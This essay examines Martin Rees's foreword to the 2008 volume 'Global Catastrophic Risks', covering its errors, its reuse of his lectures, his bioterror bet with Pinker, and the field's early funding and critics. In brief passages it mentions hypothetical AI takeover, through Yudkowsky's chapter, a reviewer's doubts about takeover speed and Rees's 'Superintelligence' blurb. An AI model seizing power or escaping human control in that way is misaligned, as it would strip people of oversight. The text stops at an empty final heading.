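# Martin Rees's Foreword to Global Catastrophic Risks (2008)

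## What the foreword says and the book it introduces

*Global Catastrophic Risks* is a collection of essays about disasters that could do serious harm to humanity as a whole, from asteroid impacts to nuclear war. Oxford University Press published it on 3 July 2008. Its editors were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, and Milan Ćirković, an astrophysicist at the Astronomical Observatory of Belgrade. The cosmologist Martin Rees wrote the foreword, which is roughly 2,100 words long and appears on pages vii to xi.

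Rees was 66 and President of the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. He was also Astronomer Royal (an honorary title), Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and a member of the House of Lords. He had published a popular book on the dangers of new technology, *Our Final Century*, in 2003.

Bostrom and Ćirković (2008) say that they conceived *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2004, while Ćirković was visiting Oxford. FHI, which became the project's home, opened the following year. They thank the philosopher John Leslie for interesting them in extreme risk "many years ago". By 2004, Bostrom had already introduced the concept of existential risk, in a paper written in 2001.

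### The volume and its definitions

Bostrom and Ćirković brought together 25 experts for the volume and sorted their chapters into four parts. Part I gives background on the far future of the stars, the psychology of apocalyptic belief, the biases that distort people's judgement of very large risks, and what insurers and policy-makers can do about such risks. Part II covers risks from nature, including super-volcanoes, comets and asteroids, and radiation from space. Part III, "Risks from unintended consequences", covers climate change, pandemics, artificial intelligence, accidents in particle accelerators and social collapse. Part IV, on hostile acts, covers nuclear war, nuclear terrorism, biotechnology, nanotechnology and totalitarian government. The editors admit that the sorting is often arbitrary. For instance, they put pandemics under unintended consequences, reasoning that human travel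 and trade spread germs around the world.

The editors also ask whether such a mixture forms a single subject, or whether they might as well have edited a book on gardening, matrix algebra and the history of Byzantium. They answer partly that some of the risks have similar effects. A large asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war would all throw soot and dust into the atmosphere and cool the climate, so whoever studies one learns something about the others. They also argue that money and attention are scarce, and that people who consider dangers one at a time tend to fix on whichever one has caught the public imagination.

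Bostrom and Ćirković define a global catastrophic risk loosely, as one that might inflict serious damage on human well-being on a global scale. They give a clear case on either side of the definition and leave the range between them vague. An earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars does not qualify, but an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars does, even if some region of the world escapes it. By this measure global catastrophes have happened many times, and the editors' partial list includes the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars.

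Existential risks are a much narrower category, limited to those that threaten either to extinguish Earth-originating intelligent life or to reduce its quality of life permanently and drastically, compared with what would otherwise have been possible. The editors plot risks on a chart with scope on one axis (from one person to all future generations) and intensity on the other (from barely noticeable to terminal). Global catastrophic risks fill the four boxes in the upper right, and existential risks are the most severe of these. Trial and error, the usual way of managing hazards, is useless against existential risks because nobody can recover from such a disaster and learn from it. The editors say that how much worse an existential disaster would be than one humanity survives depends on how much weight one gives to people who might live in the future.

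### Wells, the clock and the bomb

Rees starts with H. G. Wells, who as a young novelist lectured at the Royal Institution in London and listed things that might end the human race: something from space, a pestilence, a comet's poison, or a "wrecking madness in the mind of man". Rees dates the lecture to 1903, but Wells gave it in January 1902. The Spectator (1902) carried a notice of it on 1 February, and Rees gives the right date in *Existential Risks*, a later conference paper.

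Rees's use of the passage matters more than the wrong year. In *The Discovery of the Future*, Wells argued that science could infer the future, much as geologists had inferred a past that no one had seen. He raised the catastrophes as possibilities that nobody could rule out on scientific grounds. His list is longer than the one in the foreword and ends with the sun going cold, after which he says, "And yet one doesn't believe it." The lecture closes with our remote descendants laughing among the stars. Rees then writes that Wells's pessimism "deepened in his later years", which implies a pessimism that the lecture hardly contains. The Spectator's reporter seems not to have been alarmed, since the notice mentions Napoleon and the spread of population but no comets or plagues. Rees is fairer in his later paper, where he describes Wells as speaking mainly "in visionary mode" and quotes the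 hopeful lines first.

Rees moves from Wells's death in 1946 to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a journal that physicists in Chicago started to promote arms control. The Doomsday Clock on its cover is set closer to midnight the more precarious its keepers judge the world to be. Rees dates the journal's founding to 1946 too, but it began in 1945 and added the clock in 1947, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The clock has stood at 85 seconds since 27 January 2026, closer to midnight than ever before.

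Rees makes a plainer mistake a few lines later, when he writes that the clock went back to seventeen minutes to midnight in 1989. It stood at six minutes that year, and the *Bulletin*'s directors moved it to seventeen at the end of 1991. They explained in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A new era* (1991) that the United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty on strategic arms, a hardliners' coup in Moscow had failed, and Presidents Bush and Gorbachev had each announced large unilateral steps. The directors had never moved the hand so far at one time, and seventeen minutes was off the scale, because the designers had allowed for only fifteen. The timeline in AFP's *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* (2007), taken from the *Bulletin*, gives six minutes for 1988, ten for 1990 and seventeen for 1991. Perhaps Rees had the fall of the Berlin Wall in mind. His point still holds,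 since the end of the Cold War did lead the directors to put the clock back, but the mistake is odd for someone who was one of the *Bulletin*'s sponsors.

Rees gives the nuclear threat about 240 words. He holds that the superpowers could have stumbled into war through "muddle and miscalculation", and that most people were in denial about this while they fretted over train crashes and carcinogens in food. He thinks an exchange of tens of thousands of bombs is much less likely than it was, but the use of a few, in a regional war or by terrorists, is more likely. He warns that the danger of global nuclear war may be "merely in temporary abeyance", because a century is long enough for new superpowers to arise and face each other, and they might handle their own Cuban crisis with less skill or less luck. No one can abolish the threat for good, since it rests on physics that has been public since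 the 1930s. In January 2007, when the *Bulletin* moved its clock from seven minutes to midnight to five, *Doomsday clock moves forward 2 minutes* quoted Rees as calling nuclear weapons still "the most catastrophic and immediate threat to humanity", a ranking that does not appear in the foreword.

### Two kinds of harm

Before turning to newer dangers, Rees writes that most of the world's people are better off than any earlier generation was. He says information technology, biotechnology and nanotechnology could raise living standards in poor and rich countries while using less energy, and the world could afford to lift its two billion poorest people out of extreme poverty if governments had the will. But he warns that the same sciences will bring threats that could be "as grave as the bomb". He doubts that the clock is a good image for these threats, because they may not arrive as a sudden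 worldwide catastrophe.

Rees divides these threats by who causes them. The first kind, which includes climate change and the loss of species, is caused by everyone collectively. It takes up about 550 words, a quarter of the foreword and far more than any other topic. He is more interested in the politics of climate change than in the science, and he considers the politics harder for two reasons. Carbon dioxide emitted in Britain has no more effect in Britain than in Australia, so a remedy has to be international. The worst effects are also a century or more away, so people alive today would have to pay to benefit people not yet born. Rees opposes discounting those future people's interests too heavily. He also argues that policy-makers should give most weight to the worst case, a runaway warming that would leave much of the Earth uninhabitable, rather than to the middle of the forecast range.

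Rees writes that humans are causing a sixth great extinction, with species dying out at a thousand times the normal rate, and that we are destroying "the book of life before we have read it". He gives the usual argument that other species are useful to us, citing fish stocks and plant genes, and then says that many people, apparently including himself, also value the richness of the biosphere in its own right.

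The rest of the book doesn't share this emphasis. Bostrom and Ćirković write in their introduction that global warming gets a "disproportionate fraction" of the attention given to global risks, and they see no significant risk of it causing a global catastrophe for several decades. The book has one chapter on global warming and none on biodiversity. Bostrom and Ćirković do agree with Rees that the most worrying climate outcomes are the unlikely extremes.

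The second sort of harm comes from individuals and small groups, whom technology is making more powerful. Synthetic biology could make lethal agents cheap to produce, by design or by mistake, and the skills will be within reach of millions. Rees writes that it would not take an organised network, only "a fanatic or a weirdo" with the mentality of the people who write computer viruses. He calls the two dangers "error or terror" and asks, without answering, whether a connected society can protect itself without giving up its diversity and individualism. He rejects the idea that a technical education makes people reasonable, citing the Raëlians, who claimed to be cloning humans, and the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves in the hope that a spaceship would collect them. The foreword's only forecast with a near date is that we will "surely" confront these concerns within ten to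 twenty years, that is, by 2028.

### Later in the century, and the long view

Rees is more tentative about the decades after that. He writes that drugs and brain implants may alter human character, that deliberate modification may change the species faster than natural selection ever did, and that a post-human era may be only centuries off. He gives artificial intelligence two sentences, totalling seventeen words. One is a question, and the other says that a superintelligent machine could be the last invention humans need ever make. The British mathematician I. J. Good put forward that idea in the 1960s, and Rees credits him in the later paper but not in the foreword. He advises readers to keep their minds open, "or at least ajar", to ideas on the fringe of science fiction.

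The gap between the foreword and the book is widest on machine intelligence. Bostrom and Ćirković call superhuman machine intelligence one of the main long-term challenges to humanity's future, and arguably the main one, though they concede that it is not imminent and is a more controversial worry than pandemics. They gave the subject a full chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that people must work out how to give such a machine benign goals before they work out how to build it.

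Rees then admits that he used to think this kind of speculation was for academics in their spare moments. He changed his mind because people can now cause irreversible changes to the whole planet, whether or not they mean to. To support this view, he points out that an exploding steam boiler could do only so much harm, whereas some modern risks are global. He adds that people who buy insurance multiply the probability of a disaster by its consequences, and that the same reasoning would justify paying more attention to the scenarios in the book.

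Rees spends the last 150 words or so on a cosmologist's perspective. He says most educated people know that evolution took billions of years to produce us but still picture humans as its culmination. The Sun is less than halfway through its life and the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years, so most of evolution may be still to come. Rees thinks the twenty-first century may be decisive even on that scale, because it is the first in which one species could jeopardise "not only itself but also life's immense potential". He closes by welcoming a "fascinating and provocative book" and recommending it to scientists, policy-makers and ethicists.

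### What Rees leaves out

Rees puts no probability on any catastrophe. The only odds he gives are the one-in-a-million chance of dying in a train crash, which he cites as a needless worry. This is a real omission because he asks readers to multiply probability by consequences. He also never uses the term "existential risk", although he mentions the survival of the species once, in brackets, and his sentence about life's potential comes close to the editors' definition of it.

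Rees discusses no chapter and names no contributor, not even the two editors. Apart from the quotation from Wells, he says nothing about asteroids, eruptions or natural pandemics, so he leaves out all of Part II. With a few words changed at the end, the foreword could have introduced almost any serious book on the subject. He also doesn't mention his own book *Our Final Century*, which makes his case at greater length. Its title appears only in the contributors' biographies, on page 529.

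## The foreword beside Our Final Century and Rees's lectures

Rees's foreword does not mention his book *Our Final Century*, which was published on 1 May 2003. For years he had given talks to students and other groups about arms control, the environment and the responsibilities of scientists. In *Our Fragile Future*, an interview with Vision, he said he had gathered his notes and tried to make a book of them. He admitted that he was not an expert in many of the sciences involved, and said he had quoted experts whenever he could. He said he was writing "as a generally concerned scientist, not specifically as an astronomer".

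### The book and its odds

Rees lists his main worries in the prologue, which the bookseller eCampus reproduces. He thinks the nuclear threat is permanent but expects newer threats to overshadow it. Engineered airborne viruses could wipe out populations, and new drugs could change human character. More speculatively, self-replicating nanomachines or superintelligent computers might one day threaten us, and there is a very small chance that a physics experiment could start a chain reaction that destroys the Earth. Asteroids and super-eruptions worry him less because they are rare.

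Rees's main concern is how many people will hold destructive power. During the Cold War only a handful of leaders had it. He imagines a future with "millions of independent fingers on the button of a Doomsday machine", where one person's irrationality or mistake could doom everyone. In the next paragraph he partly retracts this, saying such a world may be too unstable ever to come about, like a very tall house of cards. But he thinks that long before then, "perhaps within a decade", some individuals will be able to cause events on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks.

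Rees called the book *Our Final Century?* In *The world in 2050 and beyond* (2014), he recalls that his British publisher deleted the question mark and the American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*, since Americans "seek instant gratification". He kept the question mark when he wrote about the book for Times Higher Education in the spring of 2003.

In the book's best-known sentence, near the end of the prologue, Rees rates the chance of today's civilisation lasting until 2100 as "no better than fifty-fifty". The science writer Jon Turney (2003), in *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called this "pretty much guesswork", because most of the dangers are very unlikely but would have very bad results.

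Rees meant a 50% chance that civilisation would suffer a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war, though people often misreport the figure as a 50% chance of human extinction. When Vision asked him whether he was predicting the end of the world, he said no; he thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He repeated this in 2014: "I didn't think we'd wipe ourselves out."

The publishers deserve much of the blame for the confusion. One British subtitle was *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival*, and the American publisher's description of *Our Final Hour* (2003) gives humanity "a mere 50/50 chance of surviving the next century". Rees added to the confusion himself. Right after giving the odds for civilisation, he warns about the whole future of life, describing a near eternity with "nothing but base matter" in it. A hurried reader could easily take the two sentences as one claim.

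In *Apocalypse Now*, a review for the Literary Review, the philosopher A. C. Grayling praised the book as "lucid, calm, profoundly well-informed" and found no scaremongering in it. He too wrote that humankind had about a 50% chance of surviving the century, but he added "at least without one or more major catastrophes", which makes the claim roughly what Rees meant.

Crispin Tickell, a former diplomat who had campaigned on climate change since the 1970s, was more doubtful. In *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (2003), he wrote that many readers would remember earlier predictions of apocalypse that had not come true. He agreed that population growth, pollution and climate change were getting worse, but denied that they put civilisation at risk and had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense" than Rees did. But he also thought that a catastrophe or two might be necessary before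 anyone took radical action, so he was perhaps less optimistic than he believed. In hindsight, he was right to complain that Rees should have said more about new diseases such as AIDS and SARS.

### What Rees reused

Rees had been giving versions of this material for five years when the volume came out, and he built much of the foreword from it. The reuse is easy to trace in two lectures. *Dark Material* (2006) is the text of his Rotblat Memorial Lecture at the Hay literary festival, in honour of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the atomic bomb project and campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades. *The Next Half-Century* (2008) is the Ditchley Foundation's annual lecture, which Rees gave to a mainly British and American audience on 12 July 2008, nine days after the volume appeared.

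The lone fanatic appears in all of these texts. In the 2003 prologue, Rees feared "just a fanatic or social misfit" with the mindset of people who design computer viruses. In his Times Higher Education article the misfit became a "weirdo", and by 2006 Rees had added "the mindset of an arsonist". He used that version in the foreword and again at Ditchley. Each time he followed it by warning that we are "kidding ourselves" if we expect technical education to make people rational, and gave the Raëlians as his example.

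At Ditchley, Rees also quoted the US National Academy of Sciences as saying that a few individuals with specialised skills could make lethal biological weapons cheaply and easily. In the foreword, he makes much the same claim about synthetic biology without citing a source.

Rees's remark about village idiots changed a little more. In both lectures, he states that the global village will have them. In the foreword, he asks whether the village can "cope with its village idiots" and adds that even one could be too many, a phrase he had used in the 2003 prologue.

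Rees compares modern risks with exploding steam boilers in both lectures and the foreword. At Hay he said that the worst a boiler could do was "limited and localised", whereas some new experiments carried "what some people call 'existential risks'". So he knew the term in 2006, and its absence from the foreword is strange. In the foreword and at Ditchley he says instead that there was an "upper bound" to how horrible an exploding boiler could be. But at Ditchley he said that for some new risks even a tiny probability is "unacceptable", while in the foreword he calls a tiny probability of global catastrophe only "deeply disquieting".

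He also used the comparison with insurance twice that summer. In the foreword he applied it to the volume's scenarios generally. He used it better in the Ditchley lecture, where he applied it to a concrete case, a pandemic, which he said could kill tens of millions of people and cost many trillions of dollars.

The cosmic ending also goes back to 2003. Rees wrote in the prologue that the "stupendous time spans of the evolutionary past" were part of common culture, and he used the line again at Hay and in the foreword. He also suggests in both lectures and the foreword that this century may be a "defining moment" even on a scale of billions of years. In the prologue and both lectures, he imagines aliens who have watched the Earth throughout its history and asks what they would see in the next hundred years. He left the aliens out of the foreword because he needed the space to recommend the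 book.

The long passage on climate and extinction is a later addition. Rees gave the environment only a short paragraph and a few scattered remarks at Hay, but it took up a large part of his Ditchley lecture, including the foreword's sentences about British emissions and the book of life. This may explain why the foreword fits so badly with the editors' view that global warming already got too much attention. Rees seems to have written about what concerned him in 2008, when he was President of the Royal Society and governments were arguing over emission targets.

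### What changed

In the foreword, Rees doesn't repeat the 50-50 odds for civilisation or another figure he had given at Hay. He had said there that the next hundred years might bring a nuclear standoff between new superpowers, which they might handle less well than the Cuban crisis, and that one would have to be an optimist to put the probability "much below 50 percent". It isn't clear whether he meant the probability of a standoff or of one that goes wrong. In the foreword he gives the same warning in nearly the same words, without the figure. He also left the figure out at Ditchley, where he said he was "diffident" about raising the subject before so many experts.

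Rees doesn't explain the omissions. He had not become much more optimistic, since in 2014 he recalled thinking that we would be "lucky to avoid devastating setbacks". Perhaps he felt that a guess suited to a popular book and a festival talk would look out of place in the foreword to a volume by specialists.

Three things in the foreword appear in neither lecture: the opening with H. G. Wells, the line about a superintelligent machine as the last invention, and Rees's admission that he "used to think" such speculation was only for academics' spare moments. The first two predate the lectures. The first chapter of Our Final Century (2003) opens with the last-invention line and then discusses Wells's lecture, beginning with his hopeful passages. Rees's change of mind can't have been recent, because by 2008 he had been warning readers about these dangers for at least five years.

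Rees also introduced the foreword's two wrong dates while rewriting. He gives the correct year for Wells's lecture in the 2003 book, and in both of his own lectures he says that the Doomsday Clock was put back when the Cold War ended, without naming a year.

### The bet on a million casualties

Rees made one forecast that people could check. In 2002 he predicted on Long Bets, a website where people stake money on long-range predictions, that one instance of bioterror or bioerror would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. The prediction in his book was stricter. New York Press reported that he wrote there that such an event "will have killed a million people" by 2020. He staked 1,000 dollars and, according to Turney, hoped to lose but expected to win.

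Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist at Harvard, took the other side of Rees's bet in 2017, for 400 dollars. Pinker had written two books about the long decline of violence, poverty and disease, and he thought people who judged the world by the news were too gloomy. He and Rees explained their reasons in a joint article, *Wagering on catastrophe* (2021).

Rees argued that biotechnology needs only small, ordinary equipment and that millions of people could misuse it. He thought governments could not enforce rules on it worldwide, just as they cannot enforce drug laws. He accepted that Pinker's trends were real but thought they could mislead. Just as investors can lose many years of gradual gains in one crash, a few extreme events account for most of the risk from pandemics.

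Pinker agreed that catastrophes are more common than a normal distribution would suggest. But he thought people overrate them, partly because they see pessimists as serious and responsible and optimists as naive. He pointed out that forecasts of doom are easy to make and had all proved false, and he argued that a very specific kind of disaster that has never happened is unlikely to happen. He also thought that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the skill and discipline to engineer a superbug.

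This last argument is a good answer to Rees's worry about a lone fanatic, but not to bioerror. An accident requires only skilled people working with a dangerous germ, and the two men note that hundreds of laboratories study and modify such germs.

Covid-19 then killed far more people than the bet required. Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the outcome depended on where the virus came from. When Rees and Pinker talked in the first week of January 2021, most experts thought it had jumped from animals to people, which would have made Pinker the winner. But neither thought they could dismiss a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and they agreed at once to wait for better evidence. By June they were warning that the bet might never be settled.

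They agreed on terms in 2022. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who believes that the virus leaked from the laboratory, described the terms in The Spectator in December 2024. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had stated that Covid more likely than not began with a laboratory leak; otherwise Pinker would win. In *Betting men*, a letter to the same magazine, Pinker (2024) explained that they had borrowed the criterion and deadline from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus because their own bet was too vague to settle.

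Ridley went through the list with a few weeks to go. The American, European, Canadian, Korean, Japanese, Singaporean, Hong Kong and German agencies had taken no position. He saw no chance of the Chinese agency or the World Health Organization blaming a laboratory, and Public Health England no longer existed.

Pinker won on these terms, though neither man seems to have published the final result. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin for COVID, with low confidence, as Klepper (2025) reported in *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab*. But this was after the deadline, and the CIA is not a public health agency.

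The bet is weak evidence about what happened in Wuhan, as Pinker pointed out. He told Ridley that he put the probability of a leak at about 0.6, which meant he probably deserved to lose, but he still expected to win. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a laboratory origin. But in 2026 the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Open Thread 446* reported that superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, still favoured a natural origin at about the same rate as two years before.

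Ridley is too generous to Rees in thinking that Covid is "exactly what he predicted", even if the virus did leak. Rees included accidents in the bet, but in the foreword he gives them only a few words and spends most of the passage on fanatics, cults and village idiots. A leak from Wuhan would have come from professional scientists at an established institute.

### The other forecasts

Rees's forecast in the foreword, that we will confront error and terror between 2018 and 2028, is much safer because he doesn't say that anyone will die. He also moved the date later. In 2003 he thought that individuals might have the power to cause a disaster on the scale of the worst terrorist attacks "perhaps within a decade", or by about 2013.

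Rees was right about error. In 2018 a team in Edmonton reported that it had synthesised horsepox, an extinct virus, which implied that someone could make smallpox in the same way. In May 2021 President Biden gave US intelligence officials 90 days to report on the origin of Covid. Governments have had to take seriously the possibility that a laboratory accident killed millions, which counts as confronting the concern whatever the truth turns out to be. The forecast looks weaker on terror. No lone biologist is known to have carried out a mass-casualty attack, and the forecast has only two years left to run. Rees could fairly reply that he predicted a concern and not an attack, but then it is hard to see what could have proved him wrong.

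It is too early to judge Rees's 50-50 odds. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 0.7% a year, and civilisation would have had roughly an 85% chance of surviving to the end of 2026. Its survival so far is therefore very weak evidence against his estimate, and even weaker if, as he believed, the danger grows as technology improves.

Rees has been modest about his record. In *How soon will robots take over the world?*, published twelve years after the book by CSER, the Cambridge research centre he co-founded, he called scientists "rotten forecasters" and said that only a few forecasts had become more certain, such as a warmer and more crowded world. His best forecast may be the one about pandemics that he made at Ditchley and left out of the foreword.

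Rees's predictions about AI were too cautious. At Ditchley he placed computers that make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize on the "fringe of science fiction". In 2024 two of the developers of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software checks every step of a proof, certified the result in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

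## What the endorsement did for the field's standing

In 2008 most people who studied global catastrophes studied only one kind. Experts on asteroids, influenza and nuclear war belonged to separate research communities. The general literature consisted of a few books, each by a single author: *The End of the World* (1996) by John Leslie, Rees's *Our Final Century*, *Catastrophe* (2004) by the American judge Richard Posner, and *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

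FHI was three years old and had started as a three-year project. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, FHI researcher Anders Sandberg (2024) recalls that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and that its first big project was an EU-funded study of human enhancement. He writes that academic funders like research that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in some discipline. FHI began with none of these, and many of its topics met "sneers of derision".

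Rees was President of the Royal Society at the time, so his endorsement could lend the field prestige. An editor choosing books for review, or a professor whose student wanted to write about extinction, might not know how to judge a chapter on superintelligent machines, but either would notice that the head of Britain's science academy thought the book worth reading.

The endorsement had a limited effect on the field's standing. The BBC had called Rees "the prophet of doom" in 2003, according to Nautilus' *The Astronomer Royal*, so his recommending a book about disasters would have surprised nobody. The book also had credibility from its publisher, Oxford University Press, and from contributors who included Posner and a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis. And Rees said almost nothing about the dangers of artificial intelligence or nanotechnology, the subjects that most needed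 his help because, unlike nuclear war and asteroids, they were not already respectable.

### The reception of the book

FHI thought Rees's name was worth using. The opening sentence of the book's web page credits Bostrom and Ćirković as editors and Rees as the foreword's author, and his line of praise stands above a quotation from *Nature*. FHI repeated both quotations on the page where it published its reports. The bookseller Schweitzer Online also prints Rees's line, but below quotations from *Nature* and the *Natural Hazards Observer*, which found the book "remarkably entertaining" and described it as "risk assessment meets science fiction". The description was meant kindly, but a foreword by Rees might have been expected to dispel any impression of science fiction.

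The fullest academic review came from Seth Baum, then at Pennsylvania State University and later a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. His *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), written for *Risk Analysis*, welcomed the volume as the first on the subject to bring many authors together. Baum thought that studying the risks side by side would show which were most pressing and expose disagreements that specialists could otherwise ignore, such as whether certain physics experiments should go ahead. He wrote that one could see the subject "emerging as its own field of study".

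Baum was particularly glad to see chapters on artificial intelligence and nanotechnology, because those topics lacked strong institutional support. He also complained that several chapters had missing references and that some were "clearly more authoritative than others". He thought the most glaring omission was biodiversity. Rees had written about biodiversity in the foreword, but Baum doesn't mention the foreword and cites Rees only for his 2003 book, in a list of earlier works.

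Other reviewers also went straight to the chapters. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) judged the one on artificial intelligence probably the most important, since few people trying to build an AI seemed to understand the possibilities it described. The reviewer found some of its claims about the speed of an AI takeover implausible, but thought the argument needed only a large advantage for whoever got there first. In the *American Spectator*, the law professor Craig Lerner wrote more drily that the world would end some day, but "we await clarification as to the proximate causes". Treder (2009), in *American Spectator reviews Catastrophic Risks*, passed this on to readers of a website run by an institute that Bostrom had co-founded. Treder had also co-written the book's chapter on nanotechnology.

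Reviewers seldom discuss forewords, so their silence about this one is only weak evidence that it made no difference. If it had an effect, it was probably to persuade people to open the book, which a review would not show. The editors do not name Rees in their acknowledgements either. He may have done no more for the volume than write the five-page foreword, much of which he adapted from his lectures.

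### The conference in Oxford

FHI launched the book at a conference at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. Bostrom and Ćirković advertised the conference as a way to increase academic interest in a "neglected area". Rees is not on the programme. Crispin Tickell, the sceptical reviewer of *Our Final Century*, gave the opening lecture. Tickell's *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) shows that he also directed the workshop for policy-makers on 21 July.

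Over the four days, physicists, insurers and arms-control experts heard one another's talks. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave two, one on artificial intelligence. FHI also informally surveyed participants on the chance of various disasters before 2100, and their median estimate for human extinction was 19%. The respondents had chosen to spend four days on the subject, so the figure is better evidence of their views than of the actual risk.

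The conference received some press coverage. A report on it in Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) quotes Bostrom rejecting both ignorance and "gloomy despondency" in favour of finding the most cost-effective precautions. IEET's *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (2008) mentions advance publicity from CNN and three articles in the magazine *Reason*. Sandberg counts the book and the conference among FHI's main early achievements, and calls the conference an important milestone in building an academic community. He doesn't mention Rees in his account of those years.

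*Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a University of Oxford case study of the influence of Bostrom's research, reports that Rees and Bostrom held a public discussion that year at Science Foo Camp, an informal gathering that *Nature* and Google helped to organise. It also reports that in 2009, while Rees was still President of the Royal Society, Bostrom advised a meeting on biomedical risk that the Society held jointly with another body. Rees may have had a hand in the invitation, but the case study contains no evidence of this, and by then Bostrom had an edited volume and his own institute, which could also explain it.

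### Where the money came from

James Martin has a much stronger claim than Rees to have made the field possible. Martin had grown rich writing and lecturing about computers. In 2005, three years before Rees's foreword appeared, he gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. *The misfit prodigy*, an account of Bostrom and FHI, reports that Bostrom's talk of existential risk had left Martin "blown away". A small part of the gift paid for FHI.

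There is no sign in Sandberg's figures that the foreword brought in money. The Martin School, which the gift created, provided FHI with £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. Sandberg says these were lean years, when researchers sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Between 2005 and 2016 the school supplied 60% of FHI's income, the insurer Amlin 20% and private donors the rest.

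Funding rose substantially only after Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. The book began in 2009 as one chapter of a planned work on existential risk and outgrew the rest. The foundation Open Philanthropy then gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the staff grew to about 40. Rees also had a small part in this success. He supplied a line for the jacket of *Superintelligence*, suggesting that people who dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction might think again after reading it. This endorsement was more pointed than the foreword because it supported the claim about AI takeover, which most needed support.

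### Rees's own centre

Rees did far more for the field by co-founding the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, his own university, than by writing the foreword. He founded it in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. By then he had stepped down as president of the Royal Society, but he was still one of the best-known scientists in Britain.

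Oxford's case study credits Bostrom's work with having "inspired the setting up" of the Cambridge centre, CSER. British universities write these case studies to win public research money, so they have every reason to claim as much credit as they can. But the claim has some support. Bostrom became an adviser to CSER, and Sandberg says that FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was instrumental in setting up the centre and became its first executive director. Ó hÉigeartaigh did some of the work on the bus between Oxford and Cambridge.

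Price told the story differently in a 2013 *New York Times* essay. He had shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Tallinn, who said that on his gloomier days he thought he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. It struck Price to hear this from someone so close to the technology, and he introduced Tallinn to Rees. On this account, Rees mattered because he was in Cambridge and had cared about the subject for a decade. His 2003 book would explain that well enough even without the foreword.

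Rees later sat on the House of Lords committee that published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021, which urged the British government to plan better for rare and severe disasters. FHI researchers were making the same case at the time and co-wrote *Future Proof*, a report on national resilience that a minister praised in a speech. Rees then edited a textbook, *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), with SJ Beard of CSER and two other colleagues.

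Historians of the field have mostly been people who work in it. Sandberg says that the systematic study of existential risk began with Bostrom's early papers and that the 2008 volume "solidified" it. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2020), Beard and the philosopher Émile Torres also trace the first wave of research to Bostrom's early work, and to transhumanism, the movement for improving human beings through technology. Beard and Rachel Bronson, then head of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, start earlier, with the scientists who campaigned against nuclear weapons. Rees fits this account better, since he came to the subject through arms control and had known some of those campaigners. But it appeared in the textbook that he co-edited, so it is not an independent view of his importance.

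### The case against borrowed prestige

At most, Rees's endorsement could reasonably persuade people to read the volume's arguments and judge for themselves, as Bayesian Investor did with the chapter on AI. It was not evidence for the arguments, since Rees is a cosmologist and, by his own account, not an expert in many of the sciences involved. It also applied equally to good and bad chapters, and Baum thought the volume had both.

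A more serious worry is that prestige can help a small group define a subject before others have a say. Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER made a similar criticism in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's most influential work rested on a "techno-utopian approach", in which the best future is one of enormous technological expansion and the worst disaster is whatever prevents it. They wrote that few people share this ideal, yet it affects which risks researchers study and which remedies they will consider, including very intrusive surveillance. They also thought that researchers relied on shaky probabilities and paid too little attention to what makes societies vulnerable. They wanted a much wider range of people to take part in decisions about risks that everyone faces.

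Defenders of the field reply that the case for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend on a utopia. Posner had already argued this in the 2008 volume, using ordinary cost-benefit analysis. As Baum summarises him, he concluded that society should be doing much more to prevent catastrophes even on very weak assumptions about the value of human survival. On probabilities, Sandberg can point to his work with Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand, who presented it at the 2008 conference. They showed that when scientists calculate a tiny risk, the chance that their theory or arithmetic is wrong may be larger than the risk itself, and they found such flaws in earlier safety assessments of particle accelerators.

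The field has a weaker answer on who gets to take part. Sandberg says that Oxford's insistence on conventional academic careers sometimes stopped FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups. That may be true, but even with a more varied staff, one Oxford institute would still have been a small group deciding what mattered for everyone.

Rees is an awkward target for Cremer and Kemp because he had expressed their worry about what people might give up for security thirteen years before they did. But he recommended the whole book, and readers who trusted him could not tell which parts he would have defended.

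### The field in 2026

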